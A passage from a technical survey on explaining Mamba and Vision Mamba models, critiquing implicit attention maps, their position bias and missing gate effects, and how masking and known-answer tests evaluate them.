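The backward scan tends to favour the first frame, whose patches enter last and decay least before the classifier reads the result. If a state coordinate keeps 99.9% of its content at each step, a patch in the last of 16 frames retains only about 5% as much as the same patch in the first frame. A method that correctly describes such a model should give early frames somewhat more weight, so a high rate is not necessarily an error.

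Picking the first frame less often is not necessarily a success either. Integrated Gradients picks it less often than READ, but its ranking of frames is much less faithful. MambaLRP picks it more than twice as often as READ, yet the two are almost equally faithful. Layer-CAM picks it most often and is the least faithful, so much of its preference for the first frame probably comes from the method.

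Part of READ's low first-frame rate comes from a deliberate correction. To score a frame, READ averages its patches and divides by the square root of a second number, which measures how much could reach the classifier from that frame regardless of its content. This second number is largest for the first frame. If the first frame averages 3 and a later one 2, and their second numbers are 4 and 1, the corrected scores are 1.5 and 2, so the later frame ranks higher. The correction is reasonable for finding frames with distinctive content, but if the model does rely more on early frames, it removes some of that reliance from the explanation. Trędowicz and colleagues do not report the first-frame rate without the correction.

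They also ran the methods on 40 clips of random noise and measured the correlation between a frame's score and its place in the clip. For the Kinetics-400 model, it was −0.29 for READ and −0.51 for MambaLRP, so both gave higher scores to earlier frames. For the Something-Something model, it was 0.07 for READ and −0.72 for MambaLRP. Since noise has no informative opening scene, the content of real videos cannot be the only reason earlier frames score higher. But the test doesn't separate the model's effect from the method's, because the model's decay also acts on noise.

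A more direct test would blank out one frame at a time in many clips and average the change in the class score for each position. Repeating this with the frames in random order would separate the effect of position from that of content. If blanking the first frame still had the largest effect, the model itself would favor the first position, and any extra preference for it in a map would come from the method used to make the map.

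### Maps of protein interfaces

Position effects also matter when researchers use these maps outside ordinary image classification. Shirali and Narasimhan (2025), in *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA*, use Vision Mamba to judge whether a computer-generated model of two bound proteins is realistic. They flatten the surfaces where the proteins meet into images, with separate channels for properties such as shape, charge and hydropathy (how strongly a surface attracts or repels water). Five Vision Mamba encoders each process one group of properties, and a sixth combines the results. The classification token is in the middle of each image sequence.

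To explain a score, they average the implicit attention maps over heads (presumably channels, since Mamba-1 has no heads) and layers, then highlight the pixels with unusually high values. The printed threshold is a z-score of at least −1.96, which would include about 97.5% of pixels if the values were normally distributed, so they probably meant 1.96. In their one worked example, a complex of two identical proteins, the map gave the most weight to hydropathy. The highlighted parts were mostly water-repelling, as one would expect at such an interface. An earlier transformer-based model also favoured hydropathy in this example.

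Shirali and Narasimhan conclude that this confirms the correctness of the model's attention. It shows that the map is plausible for one protein complex, but they did not remove the highlighted regions to see whether the score changed. They also did not correct for position. In each image, patches near the token in the scan may get more weight regardless of their content. The sixth encoder also scans its input, so a group of properties may get more weight because of its place in the sequence. Averaging the weights over many unrelated complexes would show how much of hydropathy's lead is specific to this complex. Retraining the model with the groups in a different order would show how much of the lead comes from hydropathy's place in the sequence.

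## What the matrix leaves out

A token influences later outputs partly by setting the gates, and the implicit attention matrix leaves this influence out. Ali and colleagues write that each entry "captures how" one token influences another, but that is true only while the gate values stay fixed. Transformer researchers have found other ways an exact attention matrix can be misleading, and most of them apply to Mamba too.

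### Influence through the gates

In $y_i=\sum_k\alpha_{ik}x_k$, the weights depend on the tokens, so changing $x_j$ changes the output in two ways. The product rule gives

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}=\alpha_{ij}+\sum_{k\le i}\frac{\partial\alpha_{ik}}{\partial x_j}\,x_k .$$

The map shows only the first term. The function $y=x^2$ is a simple example of the same problem. We can write it as $y=\alpha x$ with $\alpha=x$, which at $x=3$ gives the exact value, $3\times3=9$. But the slope there is 6, because raising $x$ also raises $\alpha$. Zimerman and colleagues remark that a first-order approximation can put any token-mixing layer in the form $Y=\alpha X$. In this example, such an approximation would use the slope of 6, whereas the implicit attention matrix corresponds to $\alpha=3$.

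In Mamba, the second term has a simple form if all state coordinates of the channel decay at the same rate $-a$. For a later token $i>j$,

$$\sum_{k\le i}\frac{\partial\alpha_{ik}}{\partial x_j}\,x_k=\frac{\partial\alpha_{ij}}{\partial x_j}\,x_j-a\,\frac{\partial\Delta_j}{\partial x_j}\sum_{k<j}\alpha_{ik}x_k .$$

The first part comes from token $j$'s own key. The second comes from forgetting and is proportional to what the tokens before $j$ still contribute to the output. Weights on tokens after $j$ do not change, because they depend only on later gates.

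Suppose token 1 carries the value 5 in some channel, token 2 carries 0 and token 3 carries 1. Token 2 sets the decay applied to token 1's value, and every other weight in row 3 is 1. The table compares two versions of token 2 that differ only in the decay they set.

| Decay set by token 2 | Weights in row 3 | Contributions of tokens 1, 2 and 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (0.01, 1, 1) | 0.05, 0, 1 | 1.05 |
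| 0.9 | (0.9, 1, 1) | 4.5, 0, 1 | 5.5 |

Whether the output is 1.05 or 5.5 depends on token 2, yet token 2's contribution is zero in both runs. Its weight is also the same in both, so a heat map of the raw weights would not reveal its role either. The only visible difference is in token 1's column.

Mamba computes the step size from all the channels of a token, so a token with a value of zero in one channel can still strongly affect the decay. A change in channel 7 of token 2 can therefore change the output of channel 12. The matrices have no entries for these effects because each one connects a channel only to itself.

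Rezaei Jafari and colleagues isolate the same missing term, proving that multiplying inputs by gradients leaves a remainder in the credit at each scan step because $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the input. In the example, suppose the projection $z$ sets token 2's step size and the decay is $1/(1+e^z)$, as in Gu and Dao's small case. Multiplying $z$ by its gradient then adds about 0.99 to the credit in the second run, so the scores total 6.49 instead of matching the output of 5.5.

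Treating the gates as constants removes the remainder, but then their method, like the implicit attention matrix, gives token 2 no credit for its effect on the decay. They criticise attention-based maps of Mamba for inheriting attention's limits as an explanation, but their own method shares this one.

### Many matrices give the same output

Many rows of weights can reproduce the same output. In the first run, the row (0.21, 1, 0) also gives 1.05, but all of it comes from token 1, whereas 95% comes from token 3 under the scan's own row. Token 2's weight could be any number, since it multiplies zero.

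In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved a similar result for softmax attention. They studied the transformer BERT, whose heads each have value vectors with 64 entries. When a text has more than 64 tokens, some of these vectors are linear combinations of others, so weight can move between tokens without changing the head's output. For a text of 128 tokens, the changes to a row of the attention matrix that preserve the output form a space of at least 64 dimensions. Requiring the weights to sum to one leaves at least 63. Requiring them to be positive still allows small changes, because softmax weights are never exactly zero. Infinitely many valid attention matrices therefore give the same output.

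A Mamba-1 channel has only one number per token, so from the second token on, different attention weights can produce the same output. Mamba-2 is closer to a transformer head in this respect, because 64 or 128 channels share a matrix.

Brunner and colleagues suggest keeping only the part of the weights that affects the output, which they call effective attention. To find it, they subtract from each row its projection onto the changes that leave the output the same. In BERT, effective attention and raw attention diverged as texts grew beyond 64 tokens. Raw attention peaked on the separator tokens in the middle layers, but effective attention did not, so those large weights did not affect the output. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) objects that effective attention no longer forms a probability distribution and proposes a projection whose result does.

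That objection hardly matters for Mamba, whose weights are not probabilities anyway, but effective attention fails in Mamba-1 for another reason. With one number per token, what remains of row $i$ after the subtraction is

$$\frac{y_i}{\sum_{k\le i}x_k^2}\,(x_1,\dots,x_i).$$

This is a multiple of the inputs. In the example it is about (0.20, 0, 0.04) in the first run and (1.06, 0, 0.21) in the second. Token 1 gets five times the weight of token 3 in both runs, even when almost all of token 1 has decayed from the state. Removing everything the output does not determine therefore also removes the information about what the gates did.

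The argument from alternatives has a good reply. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that Brunner and colleagues ignore how a head generates its weights. Once the analysis includes queries and keys, whether the head can produce other softmax weights depends heavily on the size of the keys. Mamba's gates also restrict the possible matrices. With a state of one number, for instance, all later tokens must weight the earlier ones in the same proportions, so an alternative chosen for one row usually doesn't fit the others. The implicit attention matrix is special because it comes from the model's own gates, not because it reproduces the output.

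Even with the right matrix, there is more than one way to divide the output among the tokens. Token 1's contribution of 4.5 in the second run is the product of its value and a decay set by token 2. One could split it equally between the two tokens, as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues do with the block's output gate. The scores would then be 2.25, 2.25 and 1, which also add up to 5.5. No row of weights can produce these scores, because token 2's value is zero.

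### The size of what a weight multiplies

In both runs, tokens 2 and 3 have a weight of 1, but token 3 contributes 1 and token 2 contributes nothing. The same problem exists in transformers. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, mentions work by Kobayashi and colleagues that corrects raw attention weights for the size of the vectors they multiply.

The SiLU activation before Mamba's scan makes the sizes of the scan inputs very uneven. If the convolution produces 5 for one token and −5 for another, their scan inputs are about 4.97 and −0.03. With equal scan weights, the first token contributes about 150 times as much as the second. The whole-block matrix accounts for this difference because it includes the activation's logistic factor, but it still leaves out the size of the value before the activation.

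Multiplying each weight by its input solves the problem within a channel. Comparing tokens across channels also requires including the output projection, which is the reason to use contribution vectors instead of averaged weights.

### Positions that no longer hold only their own token

Attention rollout tries to account for the mixing of tokens in earlier layers. Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT's 12 layers. They computed how sensitive the vector at each position was to every input token, then rescaled the sensitivities to sum to one. A position's own token accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token contributed more than the position's own token at 30% of positions.

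A learned linear map followed by a search for the nearest token in the sentence still identified 93% of the tokens from the last layer's vectors. A vector can therefore identify the token at its position even when it is mostly sensitive to other tokens. For a heat map, the low percentages matter more, because a weight on position 5 passes on whatever the vector there contains, including information from other tokens.

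These figures are for a transformer that reads in both directions, so they do not transfer directly to Mamba. In a causal Mamba model, the first position holds only the first token, since nothing before it can mix in. The first column is therefore the easiest to interpret in that respect, but Nguyen and colleagues found that in Falcon-Mamba-7B the first token is an attention sink, a token that attracts large weights whatever its content. They sampled 200 of the 4,096 channels in each layer and counted how often the first token's weight score passed a threshold of 0.3. This happened more often in deeper layers, and in the last layers the first token dominated nearly all the others.

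They explain the sink with a theory in which later token vectors turn towards the direction of the first token or its opposite. The proof assumes, among other things, that all channels share one step size and one decay rate. If something similar happens in trained models, the vectors at different positions become nearly multiples of one another in deep layers. Which position receives the weight would then have little effect on the direction of the output. The sink scores alone can't show whether this happens because they measure only weights, and BERT's attention to separator tokens suggests that large weights may have no effect.

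### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known argument about these issues concerned an older kind of model. Jain and Wallace mostly tested classifiers in which a recurrent network reads a text in both directions and a single attention layer then averages its hidden states. They compared the attention weights with two measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in the prediction after deleting the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

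The average correlation between attention weights and gradients was 0.37 on IMDB film reviews and about 0.1 on distinguishing hockey posts from baseball posts. When the researchers replaced the recurrent network with an encoder that processes each word separately, both correlations rose to about 0.65. They suspect that recurrent hidden states already mix the words, so a weight on the state at "waste" is not necessarily a weight on the word "waste".

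Their gradients held the attention weights fixed, which left out the term of the derivative that reflects changes in those weights. Deleting a word includes this effect because the model recomputes its weights. The correlations with deletion were similarly low, so the missing term cannot be the whole reason for the disagreement.

Jain and Wallace also changed the weights directly. Shuffling them often barely changed the prediction, even when one word had a large weight. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of its original value, and often found some close to the maximum possible difference. Diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes was a partial exception, because for patients classed as diabetic, moving attention away from a few telling words changed the prediction.

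Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the correlation results but reject this second argument. A trained part of the model computes the attention weights from the text, so choosing new weights separately for each text does not show that any model would produce them. Even if other weights would also work, attention may still provide an explanation without being the only one.

They also found that fixing all attention weights to be equal hardly reduced performance on two news datasets. Those tasks don't need learned attention weights, so the datasets can't test whether attention explains a model's predictions.

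To construct fairer alternatives, they trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with different attention. This worked, although the attention differed less than in Jain and Wallace's search. They then gave the attention weights to a simple model that sees each word without its context. The table shows its F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases the model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

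| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anemia | SST (film reviews) | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the imitating model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights carry information about word importance that a different model can use. On both film-review datasets, the imitating model's weights were worse than equal weights. This is good evidence that trained attention isn't arbitrary, but weaker evidence that it explains the original model's predictions, because the test measures how useful the weights are to another model. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that the alternatives are a reason for caution for anyone who wants one true, faithful interpretation.

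Serrano and Smith (2019) reached an intermediate conclusion in *Is Attention Interpretable?* by altering weights in trained text classifiers. Larger weights tended to have larger effects, but gradients predicted the effects better than the weights' sizes did. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides of the original dispute relied mainly on experiments, which makes it harder to know how well their results apply to other architectures.

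### Which arguments carry over to Mamba

Jain and Wallace's suspicion about mixed hidden states applies to Mamba almost unchanged, and probably more strongly. Their models had one recurrent encoder below one attention layer, whereas all 64 layers of Mamba-2.8B mix tokens.

Jain and Wallace's shuffling test works poorly on Mamba. Shuffling one row of a Mamba matrix usually produces a matrix that no recurrence of the same state size could compute, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection is even stronger here. A fair test would be to train a second Mamba model that gives the same predictions with different matrices. This would also require a different way to compare the matrices, because both papers used measures defined for probability distributions and the entries of Mamba's matrices can be negative.

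A related test to the comparison with equal weights is to replace the selective scan with one whose parameters are the same at every token. In Gu and Dao's Selective Copying test, this sharply lowered accuracy, so the input-dependent weights matter on that task. If the replacement didn't lower accuracy on some other task, there would be little reason to read the map there.

### Softmax weights depend on the input too

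A defender of implicit attention can reply that softmax attention maps also leave out a derivative term, since softmax weights change with the input too, and that people read those maps anyway. With the same values of 5, 0 and 1 and equal scores for all three tokens, each weight is a third and the output is 2. If token 2's score rises until its exponential is 98 times that of each other token, its weight becomes 0.98 and the output falls to 0.06. Token 2's contribution is zero in both cases, as it was in the scan.

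This defence is right that both kinds of map have the gap, but the gap is easier to notice in softmax attention. There, a token can reduce other tokens' weights only by gaining weight itself, so token 2 stands out in the map. In Mamba, a large step size erases more of the past and enlarges the token's key, but the token's weight also depends on how well that key matches the later query. If the match is zero, the token can erase the past and still have no weight. In softmax attention, token 2 lowers the weights of tokens 1 and 3 by the same factor, whereas in the scan it weakens only token 1.

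The map is easier to defend if we claim less for it. Given the gates that the model computed, $\alpha_{ij}x_j$ is exactly the amount of the scan's output at token $i$ that came from the scan input at position $j$. If a model copies a name from earlier in a text, this can help us find where the copied content entered the scan, but it doesn't show which word caused the model to keep the name.

### What gradients and interventions add

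A full gradient includes both terms of the derivative and can run through every layer of the model, but it describes only very small changes. In the forgetting example, the gradient of the output with respect to $z$ is about −0.05 when the decay is 0.01 and −0.45 when it is 0.9. By this measure, token 2 matters only one-ninth as much in the run where it erased almost all of token 1, because so little of token 1 is left that a slightly different decay makes almost no difference.

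An intervention measures the larger change. One replaces token 2, runs the model again and compares the outputs. Marking the new run with primes, the difference at token $i$ is

$$y'_i-y_i=\sum_k\alpha_{ik}(x'_k-x_k)+\sum_k(\alpha'_{ik}-\alpha_{ik})\,x'_k .$$

The first sum is the effect of the new values with the old gates, and the second is the effect of the new gates. Replacing the first version of token 2 with the second gives 0 for the values and $0.89\times5=4.45$ for the gates. In a real layer, an extra run with the new values and the old gates separates the two effects. If the values and the gates both change, the split depends on which one the experimenter changes first.

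Knockout experiments set chosen entries of the matrix to zero but leave that layer's gates unchanged, so they test only the route through the values. Even on that route, some information can bypass the zeroed entries through the convolution.

The result of an intervention also depends on what replaces the token. Deleting token 2, so that token 1 does not decay at that step, gives an output of 6. Compared with deletion, token 2 lowered the output by 4.95 in the first run and by 0.5 in the second. Replacing token 2 with a token that sets a decay of 0.5 would give an output of 3.5. Compared with that replacement, token 2 lowered the output by 2.45 in the first run and raised it by 2 in the second.

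## Testing maps by masking the input

If a map ranks the parts of an input correctly, hiding the highest-ranked parts should damage the prediction much more than hiding the lowest-ranked ones. Masking tests check this by rerunning the model on the masked input. The model recomputes all its gates, so the result includes the input's influence through the gates, which the implicit attention matrix leaves out.

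### How the test works

Ali and colleagues took their version of the test from earlier work on transformers. It has four steps:

1. Compute a map for each picture and rank the pixels by their scores.
2. Black out a growing share of the pixels, from 10% to 90%, starting with the most relevant, and record the classifier's accuracy.
3. Take the area under the accuracy curve. A good map makes accuracy fall early, so a smaller area is better.
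4. Repeat the test starting with the least relevant pixels. A good map now keeps accuracy high, so a larger area is better.

Suppose a picture has four patches and the classifier is right exactly when patch 2 is visible. A map that ranks patch 2 first does as well as possible in both removal orders. The prediction fails at the first removal when the highest-ranked patches are removed first, and it stays correct even when only patch 2 is left if the lowest-ranked patches are removed first.

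Suppose that patch 2 and patch 3 are each enough on their own, and that a map ranks patch 2 first and patch 3 last. Whichever end of the ranking is removed first, the classifier stays right until the last patch is removed. The same map therefore gets the worst possible result in one test and the best possible result in the other. Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out that erasure tests assume independent contributions, and cases like this one break that assumption.

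Both tests use only the order of the scores. Multiplying the top score by ten does not change the result, so a good result does not show that the sizes of the scores are meaningful.

### Results on ImageNet

Zimerman and colleagues compared maps from the scan-only and whole-block matrices of the small Vision Mamba, and also listed results for a small vision transformer. The last column below shows the gap, which is the second area minus the first, calculated before rounding. A larger gap is better, and a random ranking should have a gap of about zero.

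| Method | Maps from | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | Scan-only matrix | 17.3 | 34.0 | 16.8 |
| Raw attention | Whole-block matrix | 13.3 | 47.7 | 34.4 |
| Raw attention | Transformer | 20.7 | 40.8 | 20.1 |
| Rollout | Scan-only matrix | 18.8 | 41.9 | 23.1 |
| Rollout | Whole-block matrix | 12.8 | 50.0 | 37.2 |
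| Rollout | Transformer | 20.6 | 43.5 | 22.9 |
| Attribution | Scan-only matrix | 16.6 | 39.6 | 23.0 |
| Attribution | Whole-block matrix | 11.4 | 51.3 | 40.0 |
| Attribution | Transformer | 15.4 | 48.1 | 32.7 |

The whole-block matrix beats the scan-only matrix with every method and in both orders. Since the model and the task are the same, this is the best evidence so far that adding the convolution, activation and gate makes the maps more faithful. The comparison does not show which of the three matters, because the component ablation on images used object outlines instead of masking. Smoothing might also explain part of the improvement. A smoother map hides pixels in compact regions, and blacking out a compact piece of background probably does less harm than scattering black specks over the object.

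Which method performs best can depend on the masking order. With the scan-only matrix, raw attention beats rollout when the most relevant pixels are masked first, but loses by almost 8 points when the least relevant are masked first. If a paper reports only one order, the choice of order could therefore determine which method appears better.

### Why the scores cannot rank models

Comparing the Mamba rows with the transformer rows doesn't show which architecture is easier to explain, because the scores also depend on how well each model tolerates masking. Suppose two models have random maps, and the first keeps an average accuracy of 50% under masking while the second keeps 25%. Although both maps are worthless, the second model's looks better when the most relevant pixels are masked first, and the first model's looks better when the least relevant are masked first.

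Ali and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their results. With raw attention and rollout, the scan-only areas are lower than the transformer's in both orders. They suggest that Mamba may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches, and say that the scores are meant to compare methods on one model, not to decide which model is more explainable.

The gap removes this problem, since both random maps would have a gap of zero, but it still depends on the model. If one classifier relies on a single patch and another uses evidence from half the picture, a perfect map produces a larger gap for the first. The whole-block maps have larger gaps than the transformer's with all three methods, and Zimerman and colleagues conclude that they outperform the transformer's explanations. The gaps do show that the maps separate important from unimportant pixels well in this Mamba model.

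### Language models on ARC-Easy

Ali and colleagues call the two film-review tests activation (adding the most relevant words first) and pruning (removing the least relevant first). They replace each hidden word with a placeholder. The activation score tracks the probability of the correct class, so higher is better. The pruning score measures how far the model's outputs move from the originals, so lower is better.

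Zimerman and colleagues ran both tests on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, using Mamba models with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters and no fine-tuning. Switching from the scan-only to the whole-block matrix raised the activation score from 0.915 to 0.934 for the smaller model and from 0.918 to 0.939 for the larger one. It also lowered the pruning error from 1.765 to 1.588 for the smaller model and from 1.239 to 1.082 for the larger one.

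The published table's caption says that lower is better for activation and higher is better for pruning, but the arrow next to the activation score points up. The caption must have the directions reversed, because the pruning score is a squared error and Ali and colleagues define both scores in the opposite directions to the caption. Under the caption's directions, the whole-block matrix would appear to make every score worse. It actually improves the activation score by about 2% and the pruning score by 10% to 13%.

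### Object outlines and human gaze

Zimerman and colleagues also evaluated these maps against object outlines. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well a map's scores rank object pixels above background pixels.

| Method | Maps from | Pixel accuracy (%) | mAP (%) | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | Scan-only matrix | 67.64 | 74.88 | 45.09 |
| Raw attention | Whole-block matrix | 67.66 | 80.00 | 47.28 |
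| Raw attention | Transformer | 59.69 | 77.25 | 36.94 |
| Rollout | Scan-only matrix | 71.01 | 80.78 | 51.51 |
| Rollout | Whole-block matrix | 76.40 | 83.90 | 58.48 |
| Rollout | Transformer | 66.84 | 80.34 | 47.85 |
| Attribution | Scan-only matrix | 74.72 | 81.70 | 54.24 |
| Attribution | Whole-block matrix | 79.60 | 86.40 | 62.51 |
| Attribution | Transformer | 79.26 | 84.85 | 60.63 |

These scores measure plausibility. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water and gets a poor score. Scan-only attribution outlines objects better than whole-block raw attention on all three measures, but does clearly worse in both masking tests. Both sets of maps come from the same Vision Mamba model, so differences between models can't explain the disagreement.

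Good outlines can still be useful in weakly supervised segmentation, where researchers train a classifier on image labels, turn its maps into rough outlines and train a segmentation model on those. On Pascal VOC 2012, Zimerman and colleagues obtained outlines with 52.1% mIoU from a Vision Mamba model. Class activation maps from a transformer of similar size reached 36.0%, and ToCo, a more elaborate transformer method, reached 61.1%. The comparison with class activation maps changes both the model and the type of map, so it does not show which of the two made the difference.

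Human gaze is another standard of plausibility. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* compares maps from a convolutional network, a vision transformer and Vision Mamba with eye-tracking data for birds, chest X-rays and faces. The Vision Mamba maps come from MambaLRP, not from an implicit attention matrix. The X-ray gaze data all came from one radiologist. On those images, the Vision Mamba maps had the highest Jensen-Shannon similarity to the gaze maps, 0.82 out of 1, but a correlation with them of only −0.01.

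The study concludes that the maps cover the right region but get the intensities wrong. However, the Jensen-Shannon similarity of 0.82 may partly reflect how evenly the maps spread their scores. For example, if four patches have model scores of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 and gaze scores of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, the correlation is zero, but the similarity is 0.985 because both maps are almost even. Scoring a completely even map against the study's gaze data would show how much of the 0.82 comes from this effect.

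Greater similarity to human gaze did not go with higher accuracy, either. Vision Mamba classified 63.6% of the X-rays correctly, the lowest among the single models. When the researchers froze most of the vision transformer's weights during fine-tuning, its similarity to gaze rose from 0.48 to 0.65 while its accuracy fell from 81.3% to 73.8%. They say that resembling human attention does not make a model or method better.

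### What replaces the hidden pixels

The main objection to masking is that the altered inputs are unlike anything in the training data. Classifiers learn from whole photographs, so accuracy may fall because the picture looks strange, not because it has lost evidence. The mask can also add evidence, since a map that outlines a dog exactly leaves a dog-shaped hole, which may be enough to recognise a dog. In a Mamba model, a black patch also keeps its place in the scan. The model still computes a step size for it, so the patch can write to the state and erase part of what earlier patches wrote.

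Repeating a test with a different replacement can show how much this matters. Kakati and Puhan did this for MambaLIFT, which explains the difference between the class score for a picture and the score for a reference input, such as random noise. Unlike MambaLRP, MambaLIFT gives credit to the gates. When two factors of a product change, it credits each with the effect of its own change plus half of the joint effect.

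In the earlier forgetting example, token 2 set a decay of 0.9, which multiplied token 1's value of 5. If the reference has a decay of 0.5 and a value of 0, the product rises from 0 to 4.5. MambaLIFT's rule assigns 3.5 of this increase to the value and 1 to the decay. Token 2 can therefore receive some of the credit, even though its contribution in the implicit attention matrix is zero.

Kakati and Puhan tested two sizes of VMamba on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and measured the gap between the two removal orders. They replaced hidden pixels with either the mean colour or a blurred version of the picture. On the smaller model with the mean colour, MambaLIFT scored 4.16, MambaLRP 3.88 and a random ranking 0.01.

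| Model | Replacement | MambaLIFT minus MambaLRP, 95% interval | Verdict by the preset criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba-T | Mean colour | 0.22 to 0.35 | Superior |
| VMamba-B | Mean colour | 0.03 to 0.16 | Superior |
| VMamba-T | Blur | 0.00 to 0.12 | Non-inferior |
| VMamba-B | Blur | −0.03 to 0.09 | Equivalent |

So MambaLIFT does better than MambaLRP with one replacement and about as well with the other. This may be partly because Kakati and Puhan chose the settings of both methods using the mean-colour test, on a separate set of pictures. One setting that both methods share, $\gamma$, changes how convolutions divide credit between positive and negative contributions. Raising it from 0 to 0.15 increased MambaLRP's score on the tuning pictures from 1.89 to 3.79, a far larger change than any difference between the methods.

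The choice of reference input also affects the result. With the mean colour as its reference, MambaLIFT's best tuning score was 3.83, slightly below MambaLRP's 3.85. It outscored MambaLRP only when Kakati and Puhan averaged its maps over four noise references. Giving credit to the gates was therefore not enough to beat MambaLRP on this test. Kakati and Puhan did not include implicit attention maps, so their experiment does not show how those maps compare with either method.

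### Scores that add up but do not predict interventions

MambaLIFT's scores add up almost exactly to the difference they explain, a property called conservation. This is a useful check on the code, but very different maps can satisfy it. Maps computed with a black reference and with a mean-colour reference both add up correctly, yet their pixel rankings had a correlation of only 0.11.

Kakati and Puhan also tested whether a mechanism's score predicts how much the class score drops when they reset that mechanism in one block to its value for the reference input. With noise references, the rank correlation between the score and the drop was 0.29 for the content written to the state, −0.09 for the selection parameters ($\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ together), and −0.11 for the memory carried over from earlier steps.

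Across the whole network, memory received 30% of the explained difference, but blocking it in every scan raised the class score by 29% of that difference.

Scores can add up to the total change in output and still fail to predict the effect of changing one input. For example, if two factors rise from 0 to 2 and 3, their product rises from 0 to 6, and the rule assigns 3 to each. But resetting either factor to 0 removes all 6. Kakati and Puhan found that scores and interventions agreed closely when the reference differed only slightly from the picture, so the mismatch comes from large changes. Masking most of a picture is a large change, so there is good reason to measure its effect rather than infer it from a sum of scores.

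### Two practical tests

Another test is whether a map improves performance on a different task. AMPLIFY, a prompting method from Krishna and colleagues, computes attributions with a small proxy model and adds the highest-scoring words as hints to the worked examples in a prompt. Zimerman and colleagues used a 790-million-parameter Mamba model as the proxy and tested two larger Mamba models on sarcasm, common-sense and logic questions. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three tasks.

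| Model | Plain prompt (%) | Hints from scan-only maps (%) | Hints from whole-block maps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba 1.3B | 45.6 | 50.3 | 52.0 |
| Mamba 2.8B | 48.8 | 54.0 | 54.7 |

The paper states a gain of 9.8% over the plain prompt, but its figures give an average gain of 6.1 percentage points, or 13% relative. Scan-only maps already provide 4.9 of those points. Some of the gain might come from adding hints of any kind, and the comparison has no prompts with randomly chosen words to rule this out. Even a clear success would show only that the words help a different model, much like Wiegreffe and Pinter's test of attention weights, and not that the proxy model relied on them.

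Discarding tokens is closer to a masking test, because the model has to work without the tokens the map ranked low. In video experiments with a hybrid model, Jiang and colleagues found that the query-key match was a better guide to which tokens to keep than the full implicit attention weight. With all its tokens, the model averaged 61.97% on three benchmarks. Reducing the tokens in every layer, to about a quarter on average, left accuracy at 61.98% and made processing the prompt 3.8 times faster. Selecting tokens only once, at the first Mamba layer, lowered accuracy to 59.70%.

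The discarded tokens can still matter, because a token removed halfway through the network has already influenced the tokens that remain. To measure this influence, Jiang and colleagues ran the model once with all tokens and once with only the highest-ranked ones from the first layer on, then compared the vectors of those highest-ranked tokens at a deeper layer. In one setting with 256 frames, the angle between the two sets of vectors was 45.2° in the hybrid model and 22.2° in a transformer. They attribute the hybrid's larger angle to Mamba's recurrent state, although the two models also differ in size and pretraining. Masking the input prevents this influence because the masked content never enters the network.

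Their rankings also changed a lot from one layer to the next, especially in the early layers. A token ranked low in one layer may rank high in the next, which helps explain why gradual reduction worked better than a single early cut. A good result for one layer's ranking is therefore weak evidence about a map that combines all the layers.

### A minimum protocol

No single masking score is enough to trust a map, but a few inexpensive controls would rule out the most likely false successes:

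1. Compare maps only on the same model and the same inputs, in both removal orders, with confidence intervals. Choose any settings on separate inputs.
2. Include a random ranking and one that simply puts central pixels first. Objects in ImageNet tend to be near the centre, so a ranking that ignores the picture can still find them. For text, rank words by their distance from the position that makes the prediction.
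3. Use at least two replacements, such as the mean colour and a blur. If the winner changes, report that.
4. Blur each map slightly and test it again, to see how much of its score comes from smoothness.
5. Compute a second map from a copy of the model with random weights, and use it to rank the pixels for the trained model.

The last control is especially relevant to Mamba. A random ranking has no spatial pattern, but a Mamba model with random weights still has decay factors and a scan order, so its map can favour patches near the classification token. If that map scores almost as well as the trained model's map, most of the score comes from the architecture rather than from training.

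## Testing maps on tasks with a known answer

Masking tests show whether a model needs part of an input, but they don't provide a correct map to compare against. Some tasks come closer to providing one. If a model has to repeat a string of random letters, the seventh letter of its copy can only come from the seventh letter of the original. In translation, a bilingual person can match most English words to German ones. In a retrieval task, the experimenter knows where the answer is. A good map should give its highest scores to these known input tokens.

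Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human labels applies here too, because a known answer shows which tokens the model should use, and the model may use others. A model that copies random letters correctly must get them from the input, but a translation model can often predict a word from other context. For example, "morning" is likely after "Good" whether or not the model reads "Morgen". When a model answers wrongly, it may have failed to use the correct token.

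Even in a copying task, the known answer applies to the whole model, not to each layer. An early layer may move the seventh letter to position 8. If a later layer copies it from there, a large weight on position 8 is correct for the later layer.

### Contribution vectors

Pitorro and Treviso tested their method, LaTIM, on all three kinds of task in a 2025 ACL paper. Ali and colleagues' maps average the weights over channels, whereas LaTIM first computes the whole vector that one token adds to a block's output at another token, then turns that vector into a score.

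In one channel, let $u_j$ be token $j$'s value after the input projection, $f_s$ the filter of the convolution and $g_i$ the gate. Token $j$'s contribution to the gated output at token $i$ is

$$c_{ij}=g_i\sum_{s=0}^{K-1}\alpha_{i,j+s}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(f_su_j),$$

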